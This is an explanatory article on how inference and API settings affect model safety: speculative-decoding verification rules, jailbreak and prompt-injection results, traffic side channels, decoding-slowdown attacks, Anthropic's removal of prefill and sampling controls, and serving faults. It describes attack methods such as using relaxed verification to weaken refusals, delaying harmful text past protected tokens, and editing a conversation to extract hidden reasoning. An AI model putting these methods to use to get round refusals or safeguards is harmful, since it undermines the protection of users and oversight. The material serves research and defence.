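Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the target gives to token $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the draft gives it. Exact verification, also called lossless, accepts a guessed token with probability

$$\alpha(x) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

After a rejection, the engine discards the guess and everything the draft wrote after it. It then draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which contains only tokens that the draft proposes less often than the target would:

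$$R(x) = \frac{\max(0,\ q(x)-p(x))}{\sum_u \max(0,\ q(u)-p(u))}$$

Suppose a reply can begin only with refusal or compliance. The target model gives these probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the draft model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The engine always accepts a drafted refusal, because 0.9/0.4 is more than 1. It accepts drafted compliance with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, so the output complies with probability 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. The engine rejects the draft with the remaining probability of 0.5, and always replaces it with a refusal. The output therefore refuses with probability 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which matches the target.

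This works for any draft because accepted guesses give each token probability $\min(p,q)$ and replacements add $\max(0,q-p)$, which always sum to $q$. A bad draft makes the engine slower but doesn't change how likely any reply is.

Relaxed (or lossy) verification accepts more guesses to save time. One such rule adds a fixed amount to every acceptance probability, capped at 1. If that amount is 0.2, the engine accepts a complying guess with probability 0.367 instead of 0.167, and the chance of a complying reply rises from 0.1 to 0.22. The share of guesses accepted rises only from 50% to 62%.

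Relaxation moves the output probabilities from the target's towards the draft's. With a large enough addition, the compliance rate in the example would reach the draft's rate of 0.6. If the draft refused more often than the target, relaxation would make refusals more likely.

The problem persists under greedy decoding. At temperature zero, the target in the example always refuses and the draft always complies. Exact verification accepts a draft token only if it is the target's top choice, so every reply is a refusal. If the relaxed rule adds 0.2 to the acceptance probability, it accepts the complying token one time in five.

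### Exact verification with a harmful draft

The proof covers the rule, but an engine could still implement it wrongly. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested vLLM 0.19 on three pairs of Llama and Qwen models, with targets of up to 3 billion parameters. The 953 prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. The core experiment produced 16,783 samples and an expansion added 48,072.

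The most demanding test used a draft that Kadadekar had trained to prefer harmful replies. By itself, this draft refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft. With an unaltered Llama target, the output was the same whichever draft was used, in all 4,006 samples. Using a 4-bit copy of the ordinary draft didn't change the output either. As Kadadekar points out, the acceptance rule predicts this result, so the test is mainly useful as a check on vLLM's code.

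Under strict verification, 267 of 2,859 replies differed from what the target wrote without a draft, and the safety label changed in ten of them. Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* says that both rounding and changes in batch size can cause such differences. vLLM's developers test that greedy output is the same with and without speculation, but they don't guarantee that the computed probabilities stay the same from run to run.

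Kadadekar then repeated the experiment in bf16, a 16-bit number format that rounds more coarsely than the original one. According to the results section, 36% to 53% of replies stayed identical, though the abstract gives this as the share that changed. Some safety rates rose and others fell, by at most 2.7 percentage points. As with 8-bit weights, rounding changed the wording of many replies but had very little effect on the overall refusal rate.

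To support the claim of no effect, Kadadekar used an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test can miss a real difference just because it has too little data. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two rates differ by at least some margin, here 3 points, and asks whether the data can rule that out. It tests two possibilities:

$$p_{\text{spec}} - p_{\text{target}} \ge 0.03 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{spec}} - p_{\text{target}} \le -0.03$$

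Here $p_{\text{spec}}$ and $p_{\text{target}}$ are the rates with and without speculation. The two setups count as equivalent only if the data reject both possibilities. In the core experiment, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two used general-knowledge tests, on which Kadadekar says the scores were identical.

These passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Kadadekar estimates that each model pair had only enough data to detect a difference of 7.4 to 8.3 points, far larger than the 3-point margin. The 2.7-point change in the bf16 run also counted as a pass, although ruling out a 3-point difference would have taken many more replies than the experiment had. The matched replies are better evidence against a large effect, because the label changed in only ten of 2,859 comparisons.

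Kadadekar limits the conclusion to temperature zero, this version of vLLM, two model families and these benchmarks. The conclusion doesn't cover EAGLE or Medusa, popular methods that guess tokens with small added components instead of a separate draft model. The expansion relied on phrase matching to detect refusals. A 70-billion-parameter target refused 83.9% of harmful requests when run with a draft model, but Kadadekar didn't run it without one, so the figure has no baseline.

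Part of the study used a second acceptance setting, which Kadadekar calls typical acceptance and describes as a relaxed rule. It changed two to four verdicts per 953 prompts, in no consistent direction. This is weak evidence about relaxed rules, because both settings require an almost exact match at temperature zero. The setting may not have been a relaxed rule at all, since vLLM's listed options are strict (the default), probabilistic and synthetic, and none is called typical acceptance.

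Kadadekar suggests that hosts can skip a separate safety test when they add speculative decoding at temperature zero. That's reasonable for the tested setup, though comparing a few hundred greedy replies with and without the draft model takes little compute and would catch a faulty implementation. Skipping the safety test would be a mistake for a host that has relaxed the verification rule.

### Six relaxed rules

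In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported tests of six relaxed methods, including the one that adds a fixed amount. Another, MARS, accepts the target's second choice if its score is close to the first choice's. A third, FSD, accepts a guess when the two models' probabilities are similar enough overall. Zhang and colleagues say that several widely used engines support relaxed verification. Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* documents an option, off by default, to relax acceptance during a model's reasoning. The early part of the reasoning often determines whether a model refuses, so a host shouldn't assume that relaxing acceptance only during reasoning is harmless.

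The main experiments paired an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 target with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama target with a 1-billion-parameter draft. Two tests measured resistance to attack, one with the 200 jailbreaks and the other with 200 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material a model is working on. The other two measured ordinary ability, one with 164 programming problems and the other with 200 arithmetic problems. GPT-4o mini judged whether the attacks succeeded.

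Zhang and colleagues report how much of the target's advantage over the draft survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{x - x_{\text{draft}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{draft}}}$$

Here $x$ is the score with speculative decoding, and higher scores are better on every test. Retention is 1 when this score matches the target model's alone and 0 when it matches the draft model's alone. The table gives average retention, with the relaxed methods averaged over settings from cautious to aggressive. The last column adds SecureSD, the researchers' remedy, which applies the exact rule to the first token of the reply.

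| Target model | Test | Exact rule | Relaxed rules | Relaxed, with SecureSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreaks | 1.019 | 0.782 | 1.052 |
| | Prompt injections | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.814 |
| | Programming | 0.947 | 0.874 | 0.866 |
| | Arithmetic | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.978 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks | 0.909 | 0.682 | 0.724 |
| | Prompt injections | 0.983 | 0.755 | 0.854 |
| | Programming | 0.933 | 0.814 | 0.832 |
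| | Arithmetic | 0.976 | 0.915 | 0.930 |

For Qwen3, the relaxed rules kept 0.782 of the target model's advantage over the draft model on jailbreaks and 0.932 on arithmetic. The difference is larger in raw scores because the draft was further behind the target on the attacks than on the other tests. Relaxing the rule lowered resistance to attack by 17 to 18 percentage points on both safety tests for both models, but lowered programming and arithmetic scores by only about 3 points. A host that tested only capability would probably have accepted the change.

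Those figures compare the relaxed rules with exact verification, which is a fairer baseline than the target alone because the exact results also differ from the target's. At temperature zero, exact verification should reproduce the target's text apart from rounding differences. Yet Llama's retention on jailbreaks was only 0.909, with about 15 more of the 200 attacks succeeding than against the target alone. Its retention on programming was 0.933, a difference of only three problems. Batching may have contributed, since the engine processed 32 requests at a time, and so may errors by the judge. Differences of a few points in this study are therefore hard to interpret, but a fall of 17 points is too large to dismiss.

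For several methods, arithmetic and programming scores held steady until the engine accepted about 70% of guesses, while resistance to attack often started to fall at around 30%. The methods also differed widely in how much of the target model's advantage on jailbreaks they kept. On Qwen3, MARS kept 0.993 of it and SpecCascade kept 0.566. FSD kept 0.927 on Qwen3 but only 0.610 on Llama, so a good result with one pair of models doesn't establish that a method is safe with another.

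The relaxed rules added little speed on ordinary work. On arithmetic, exact verification made Qwen3 1.81 times as fast, and the relaxed rules averaged 1.82, though the fastest reached 1.96. On jailbreaks, the average speed-up rose from 1.05 with exact verification to 1.54 with the relaxed rules. Exact verification was slow there because the target model often rejected the draft model's tokens, so much of the gain came from accepting tokens that the target would have replaced. The rise the paper reports in Qwen3's average speed-up, from 1.05 to 1.49, covers only the two safety tests.

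The contrast between safety and ability was less clear with larger targets. With Llama-3.3-70B, retention was 0.571 on jailbreaks, 0.512 on prompt injections and 0.500 on programming. With Qwen3-32B, it was about 0.65 on both programming and prompt injections. A programming test would have revealed a problem with both targets, although retention was higher on arithmetic, at 0.791 and 0.820 respectively. These runs have no exact-verification baseline.

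### Protecting the first tokens

Zhang and colleagues explain the losses with a limit on how far relaxed verification can change an average score. If $M$ is a score between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{relaxed}}[M] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{exact}}[M]\,\big| \;\le\; \sum_{t} D_t\, I_t$$

$D_t$ is the distance between the relaxed and exact probabilities at position $t$, measured as half the sum of their absolute differences. In the two-token example it is 0.12. $I_t$ is the most that the choice of token at that position can change the expected score. If the first token settled whether the reply was harmful, $I_1$ would be 1, and that token alone could raise the harmful rate by up to 0.12, which is the increase in the example.

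The researchers estimated both quantities and found that the distance was largest at the start of the reply and soon shrank. To estimate $I_t$, they tried several likely tokens at a position, let the target model finish each reply many times, and compared the average scores. The choice of token mattered mostly at the start on the safety tests, but throughout the reply on arithmetic and programming, since a mistake at any step can spoil the answer. The safety result fits the earlier evidence that a reply's opening words strongly affect whether the model refuses.

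An upper limit can't show what caused the losses, but SecureSD tests the explanation directly. It mixes the two rules:

$$\alpha_t = (1-\eta_t)\,\alpha_t^{\text{exact}} + \eta_t\,\alpha_t^{\text{relaxed}}$$

It applies the same mixture to the distribution that supplies replacements. In the simplest version, $\eta_t$ is 0 for the first few tokens and 1 afterwards, so the engine checks those tokens exactly and relaxes the rule for the rest. Smoother transitions gave similar protection but were slower.

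Protecting one token restored Qwen3's resistance to jailbreaks but raised Llama's retention by only 0.042. Protecting four tokens raised Llama's retention by 0.321. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama's relaxed probabilities stayed further from the exact ones for several tokens. The first word of a Llama refusal may also be uninformative, since "I" can begin either a refusal or a compliant reply. Protecting four tokens hardly changed the average speed, while protecting eight lowered the speed-up on jailbreaks by about 0.05 for both models. The gain on jailbreaks was nearly the same at temperatures from 0 to 1.0.

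Qwen3's retention of 1.052 means it resisted more jailbreaks with SecureSD than the target did alone. Following the target more closely can't explain this. The gain may be noise, or the weak draft may have made some harmful replies too poor for the judge to count as successful attacks.

SecureSD was less effective against prompt injections. With one protected token, both models still scored well below their results under exact verification. Protecting eight tokens recovered more for Qwen3. On AgentDojo, which tests whether a model completes its task under attack, SecureSD raised Qwen3's retention from 0.696 to 0.808. The target alone succeeded only 26.4% of the time, so this gain is about 2 percentage points.

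An attacker who knows about the defence could try to delay the harmful part of a reply until after the protected tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 prompt injections and 12 protected tokens. SecureSD raised the share of failed attacks from 41.5% to 60.5% for Qwen3, compared with 62.5% for the target alone, and the result for Llama was similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a reply starts as the target would start it, the draft's harmful guesses differ more from the target's probabilities, so even a relaxed rule rejects more of them. The paper's reviewers called the evaluation of such attacks a good first step but limited. Zhang and colleagues replied that SecureSD is meant only to undo the harm from relaxing the rule and doesn't fix weaknesses in the target.

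Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed *SafeSpec* to make the target model safer than it would be alone. The draft model proposes whole steps of a reply. The target scores each step for quality, and a small classifier scores its safety from the target's activations. If a step looks unsafe, the engine goes back, adds a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful, and has the draft model write several alternatives. This resampling can find a safe step even when safe ones are rare, much as repeated sampling can expose a rare harmful reply. On Qwen3-32B, the researchers report a 15% reduction in attack success and a 2.06-fold speed-up on harmless requests. A harmful step can still get through if every alternative is bad or the classifier is wrong, because the system picks the alternative with the highest safety score and stops intervening after a set number of attempts. SafeSpec is a form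 of relaxed verification because the target approves steps by their quality instead of comparing token probabilities, so the output doesn't keep the target's distribution.

### Why the two studies reached different results

The acceptance rule explains most of the difference between the two studies' results. Kadadekar tested settings that, at temperature zero, accept almost only the target model's top choice, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately accepted other tokens. Temperature doesn't explain the difference, because both studies' main experiments used temperature zero.

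The prompts and draft models probably mattered too. Kadadekar's ordinary Llama draft model refused 93% of plain harmful requests by itself, so even a relaxed rule might have done little harm on those prompts. The draft models in the other study resisted only 10% to 20% of jailbreaks, so relaxing the rule could do much more harm. That study also tested widely varying amounts of relaxation, and its averages include aggressive settings that a careful host might never choose.

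Nobody has run Kadadekar's test on a relaxed rule, keeping the engine, models and prompts the same and comparing the replies one by one. That would separate the rule's effect from those of rounding, batching and the judge, which could all have contributed to the uneven results for exact verification in Zhang and colleagues' table. There is also little direct evidence on exact verification above temperature zero. The proof still applies there, but replies vary between samples anyway, so a tester would have to compare refusal rates over many samples instead of individual texts.

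Until someone does this, a host can rely on exact verification, if the engine implements it correctly, to keep the target's refusal rate. A host that relaxes verification has to test the target and draft models together, with the settings it will use, and repeat the test whenever it changes the draft model.

### What accepted guesses reveal, and how attackers can reduce them

Even exact verification can leak information about a conversation. Many services send a reply as the model writes it, and when the target model accepts several guesses at once, the next network packet is larger. Encryption hides the words but not the packet sizes, so someone watching the network can see a pattern that depends on the question and the reply.

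Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested whether this pattern could identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. At temperature 0.3, their classifier was right 77.6% of the time for EAGLE on a remote vLLM server and 91.6% to 100% of the time for three other methods. At temperature 1.0, accuracy fell to 24% for EAGLE but was still 99.6% for a method that retrieves its guesses from a store of text. When the classifier was trained only on similar questions, accuracy was 20% to 40%.

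These results apply to a short list of expected questions, and an open-ended chatbot would be much harder to monitor this way. But a service that answers a limited range of medical questions could still reveal a user's illness. Wei and colleagues also cite Soleimani and colleagues (2025), who inferred private details from traffic to medical and financial applications.

Combining the tokens from several steps before the host sends them cut the attack's accuracy by up to 50%. Adding random padding cut it by 70% but made packet contents up to 8.7 times as large. Padding every packet to the same size cut it by 98% but required 230 times as much data. The increase is so large because a packet normally carries only a few words, but the extra data might still be expensive for a busy service.

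Two studies from 2026 describe inputs that make the target reject far more guesses, which removes much of the benefit of speculative decoding. *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) roughly halved the speed-up on two Vicuna models, which are several years old. In one test, perplexity rose from 2.5 to 49.2, so the replies had become much less natural, although according to the abstract the attack preserves perplexity.

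Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, used altered text to raise the average time per arithmetic answer from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. The same text more than doubled the time for programming problems but cut the share solved from 82.9% to 68.3%. Decoding speed on those problems fell by only 30.5%, so the replies probably also became longer.

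Both attacks mainly raise the host's costs and slow the service for other users. To prepare the inputs, the attacker needs copies of the target and draft models, which are easier to get when both are open-weight. Wang and colleagues suggest that hosts monitor the share of accepted guesses and switch to the target alone when it drops sharply. They haven't tested this defense, but it would limit repeated losses. It wouldn't reliably detect weakened refusals, because relaxed verification raises the share of accepted guesses as it weakens refusals, and a compressed cache can remove refusals while that share stays near normal.

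## The settings Anthropic removed from its API

Raising the temperature, writing the start of a reply and forcing its format are possible only if the service accepts such requests. A company that serves its own closed model can stop accepting them. Anthropic did so in stages between August 2025 and November 2026, on the API through which other companies' programs use its Claude models. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give dates for most of the steps.

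### Sampling settings and prefill

Anthropic was still giving callers more control in January 2025, when it extended response prefill to requests that use tools. In May it lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models to improve answers and reduce errors in tool calls, but callers could change it back.

The first restriction came in August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1, which lets a caller set temperature or top-p but not both. Anthropic applied the same rule to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that autumn. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both released in February 2026, reject prefill. In a forum report titled *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity posted the error message that the conversation must end with a user message.

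Opus 4.7 followed in April 2026. Its release note mentions breaking changes without listing them, but Anthropic lists them in its guide to moving to Opus 5. On Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, the API returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic applied the same rule to Sonnet 5 in June. In August, it removed the three sampling fields from its Python library, so a program that uses the new version and sets any of them fails before it sends a request. In October, Anthropic warned that Haiku 5.5 can reject both sampling settings and prefill.

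The table shows what five of the models accept. The last two columns concern forced tool use and replayed reasoning, which Anthropic restricted later.

| Model | Released | Sampling settings | Prefill | Forced tool use | Check on replayed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Temperature or top-p, not both | Yes | Yes | None |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Adjustable | No | Yes | None |
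| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Defaults only | No | Yes | None |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Defaults only | No | No | New accounts |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Defaults only | No | No | All accounts |

Anthropic has said more about what developers should use instead of these settings than about why it removed them. It recommends steering the model with prompts instead of sampling settings. In place of prefill, it suggests system-prompt instructions or structured outputs, which make a reply follow a given data format. It also notes that temperature zero, which some developers used to get the same reply every time, never guaranteed identical outputs. The release notes don't give safety as a reason for removing the sampling settings or prefill.

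The changes may still improve safety. Without prefill, a caller can't open the model's reply with words that imply agreement. How much this protects Claude is unclear, because Struppek and colleagues ran their large test of prefill attacks only on open-weight models. Fixing the sampling settings stops callers from raising the temperature, but it doesn't guarantee refusals. The API's default temperature was 1 in February 2025, the last time the release notes mention it. If it still is, replies to the same request vary, and someone who sends a harmful request fifty times has fifty chances of getting a harmful answer. Fixing the settings also stops cautious developers from choosing greedy decoding to make replies vary less.

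Callers have also gained a setting called effort, which has five levels from low to max and controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The default is medium on Opus 5.5 and high on Fable 5.2. Two callers can therefore still run the same model in noticeably different ways, so testers who report refusal rates for these models should also report the effort level, as they would once have reported the temperature.

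### Forced tool use

A developer can give a model tools, such as a search function or a form for recording an order. Normally the model can respond with or without calling one. Under forced tool use, the request requires it to call a tool, either any of them or a specific one, whatever the user has asked. Developers used this to make sure a program got data it could process instead of a paragraph of text.

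Fable 5.1 rejected forced tool use from its release in September 2026, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did the same later that month. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the change without giving a reason. Callers can't turn off the model's reasoning on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 still accepts forced tool use, so mandatory reasoning alone doesn't explain the change.

Forcing a tool call, like imposing a grammar, prevents the model from replying in ordinary sentences, which is how it usually refuses. Removing the setting that forces tool calls could therefore help preserve refusals, though Anthropic hasn't said that this was the aim.

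The replacements give weaker guarantees. A developer can tell the model in the prompt to call a tool, but the model might not do so. A "strict" option ensures only that any call it does make matches the required format. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs or strict tool calls with either model, so they have to check the format in their own code.

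### Replayed reasoning

Anthropic has explained its latest restriction in much more detail. Before answering, Claude writes out its reasoning, which the API returns to the caller as an encrypted "thinking block". The model keeps no memory between requests, so on the next turn the caller's program sends back the system prompt, the list of tools, the earlier messages and the thinking blocks. Claude can then build on its earlier reasoning, even though the caller never sees it.

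A caller's program could also change the conversation before sending it back. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that people exploited this by editing what came before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Such reasoning is valuable in bulk for distillation, the training of one model to copy a stronger one. Anthropic prohibits distillation and says that distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts.

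The API therefore runs a prefix check. For every thinking block a caller sends back, it checks whether the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote the block. If anything has changed, the request fails. Callers can ask the API to drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without that part of its reasoning. Anthropic advises against relying on this for long, since the model may have to write much more to make up for the missing reasoning.

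Anthropic introduced the check gradually. When Fable 5.1 came out, the API enforced it only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. For older accounts, Anthropic recorded mismatches but acted on them only if the caller had chosen how to handle them. The same rules apply to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Since 9 November, the API has enforced the check for every account on Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2.

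Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that thinking blocks are also tied to models and accounts. For example, Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.2's blocks, though Fable 5.2 can read Opus 5.5's on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic says that limiting how reasoning passes from advanced models to weaker ones with weaker safeguards is another measure against distillation. Blocks from four recent models, including Fable 5.2, work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. This makes it harder for distillers to move their collected transcripts to a new account after a ban. It also protects ordinary users who share transcripts, because a block they can't read may contain their private information.

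Anthropic defends the check on safety grounds, arguing that a model trained on stolen reasoning can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards Anthropic built against cyberattacks and weapons development. That concern is about other companies' models, and Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in the check. The check isn't designed to stop Claude itself from answering harmful requests. A caller can still edit a conversation freely, as long as they remove the thinking blocks that follow the edit.

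Anthropic acknowledges that many programs edit conversations for good reasons, such as shortening a long history, inserting a reminder or changing the available tools. It offers replacements for each, including a service that summarises older messages and a way to add instructions or tools partway through without altering what came before. If a program connects Fable 5.2 to a remote tool server and that server's list of tools changes between requests, the API counts this as an edit and returns an error, even though the change came from outside the developer's code. To avoid the error, the developer has to set a fixed list of tools in advance.

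### A watermark that depends on sampling

On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Sonnet 4.6 now carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a detector recognise it as Claude's. Anthropic added that the watermark might be missing if a request changed temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* includes the same warning for five more models: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It has no such warning for Opus 4.7 or later models, for which Anthropic's API doesn't let callers change these settings.

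Anthropic has promised more technical detail, but the dependence on sampling suggests that the watermark lies in the choice of tokens, as it does in many text watermarks. When several tokens would work about equally well, the engine favours some of them according to a secret rule, and a detector later checks whether the favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance. If a caller sets top-k to 1, the engine has only one token to choose from at each step, so it can't favour any. Other settings might weaken the pattern less. Anthropic says only that the mark may be unreliable, and gives no rates.

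The watermark has legal weight because Anthropic has signed the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Under the code, Anthropic models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 mark their text from the first day, while older models have a transition period. Anthropic removed the sampling settings in April, months before this deadline, and hasn't connected the removal to the watermark, so protecting the watermark may not have been the reason.

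Most callers can't check whether a setting has removed the mark, because the detector is in private preview. It is open to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and other eligible groups, and to some companies that have to verify their own output. Anthropic warns that very short passages give no reliable signal, so testers with access still need longer ones. Heavy editing or translation can also remove the mark, so its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

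### Other providers, cloud platforms and gateways

Other closed providers have kept some of these controls. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes two penalties that callers can set from −2.0 to just under 2.0. Positive values make the model less likely to repeat tokens. Callers can also fix the random seed so that the model repeats a reply where possible. Google doesn't guarantee this, and says that changing a setting such as temperature can alter the reply even with the same seed. Other settings can return more information about the tokens in a reply.

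OpenAI's API accepted grammars for whole programming languages when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, whereas Anthropic's structured outputs cover JSON. OpenAI's request format also has an option that requires a tool call. LiteLLM, a gateway that translates requests from one provider's format into another's, converts this option into the Anthropic setting that Fable 5.1 rejects, so a request that worked on Fable 5 fails on Fable 5.1.

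When a request fails, the developer at least learns that something has changed. OpenRouter instead ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting for Opus 4.7, and the request succeeds. A researcher who used OpenRouter to measure refusals at five temperatures from 0 to 1 would get all five sets of replies from the same default settings, and could easily conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's refusals. OpenRouter also fills in some settings that a caller leaves out, including a temperature of 1.0, according to its *Parameters* page.

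Documentation for the cloud platforms can be misleading too. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, lists a maximum top-k of 500 and a default top-p of 0.999, which Anthropic dropped as the default in its own API in May 2025. The page refers to Claude 3 models, so parts of it may be out of date. Bedrock does enforce the newer restriction on Opus 4.7, as users of the coding tool Cursor discovered. In a forum thread, *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor's staff confirmed that the tool was still sending a temperature and that the model no longer accepted one.

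### What the restrictions cost

Developers lose some repeatability, and how much depends on the model. In Monteuuis and colleagues' test at temperature zero, Haiku 4.5 almost always repeated its replies exactly, but Sonnet 4.6 often didn't. A developer who relied on Haiku 4.5's consistency to test a program loses a useful tool when they move to Haiku 5.5. Structured outputs are probably better than prefill was for controlling a reply's format, since they enforce the format instead of only encouraging it.

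The loss is greater for outside researchers, because several of the tests in earlier sections need the settings that Anthropic removed. They can't use the public API to measure how Fable 5.2 responds to a forced opening or how its refusals change with temperature. Callers can't exploit these weaknesses through that API either, so the missing measurements matter less for judging the service than for judging the model. A developer could use prefills to test whether safety training goes deeper than the first few tokens, but outsiders would have to rely on the developer's report of the result.

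Losing greedy decoding also makes it harder to notice changes in a service. Greedy decoding usually gives the same reply to the same prompt, so a tester can send the same prompts before and after an update and examine the replies that differ. Under ordinary sampling, replies vary even without an update, so the tester has to compare rates instead. If an update raised the share of harmful replies from 2% to 4%, a tester would need to label about 1,140 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

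Anthropic is retiring older models that still accept the settings. Sonnet 4.5, which takes both a temperature and a prefill, is scheduled for retirement on 30 November 2026. Researchers can apply for continued access to some retired models, including Opus 4.1, through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, which could let them repeat older experiments. The release notes don't mention any way for researchers to use the removed settings on current models.

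## Serving faults and third-party hosts: checking which stack answered

Anthropic removed those settings deliberately and documented most of the changes, but a stack can also change because of a fault that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and early September 2025. All three were in the software and servers that ran the models.

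### Three faults at one company

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18%.

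On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips, began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The remaining fault was in token selection. To save time, Anthropic's engine used an approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but at certain batch sizes it dropped the most probable one. Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024, when the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature zero, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The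 workaround had been hiding the fault in the approximate search. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic thinks it also affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests, but did not say what share of requests was affected.

This fault is the most worrying of the three for safety, because the most probable first token in a reply to a harmful request is usually the start of a refusal. In the earlier example, where a refusing token has probability 0.98, dropping it would leave only the complying one. A real model can normally begin a refusal in several ways, so the effect would be smaller. Anthropic reported lower quality but gave no refusal rates.

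Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens may hardly change a score. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, and the token-selection fault could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

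Callers learned the details late. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that one of the two had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic has since switched to an exact search and moved more of the arithmetic from 16 to 32 bits, which it says reduces efficiency slightly. It also designed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live service. Mike Hearn, a commenter InfoQ quotes, objected that Anthropic was relying on evaluations when it seemed to lack basic automated tests of the code. His criticism is reasonable, because checking directly that the search keeps the most probable token would be much more sensitive than a benchmark score, though the check would have to cover many batch sizes.

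A fault can also lie in a product built on top of the API. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes that degraded Claude Code in March and April 2026 but did not affect the API or the weights, so testing the model through the API would not have revealed the problem. One change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful, according to the explanation Willison (2026) quotes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

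### One model on many hosts

Anthropic could inspect its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't inspect those of the other companies that host it. In October 2026, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 hosts for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and at least one listing didn't state the numerical precision used.

Moonshot began measuring the differences between hosts in 2025, after complaints about how its Kimi K2 models called tools. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests, using a score called F1:

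$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of requests on which both the host and Moonshot's service called a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the host did, and $FN$ the number on which only Moonshot's service did. The verifier also counts how many of the host's tool calls fit the required data format. The table shows some of the results for one K2 model on 15 November 2025.

| Host or engine | F1 | Tool calls | Calls in a valid format |
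|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | 80% or more | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

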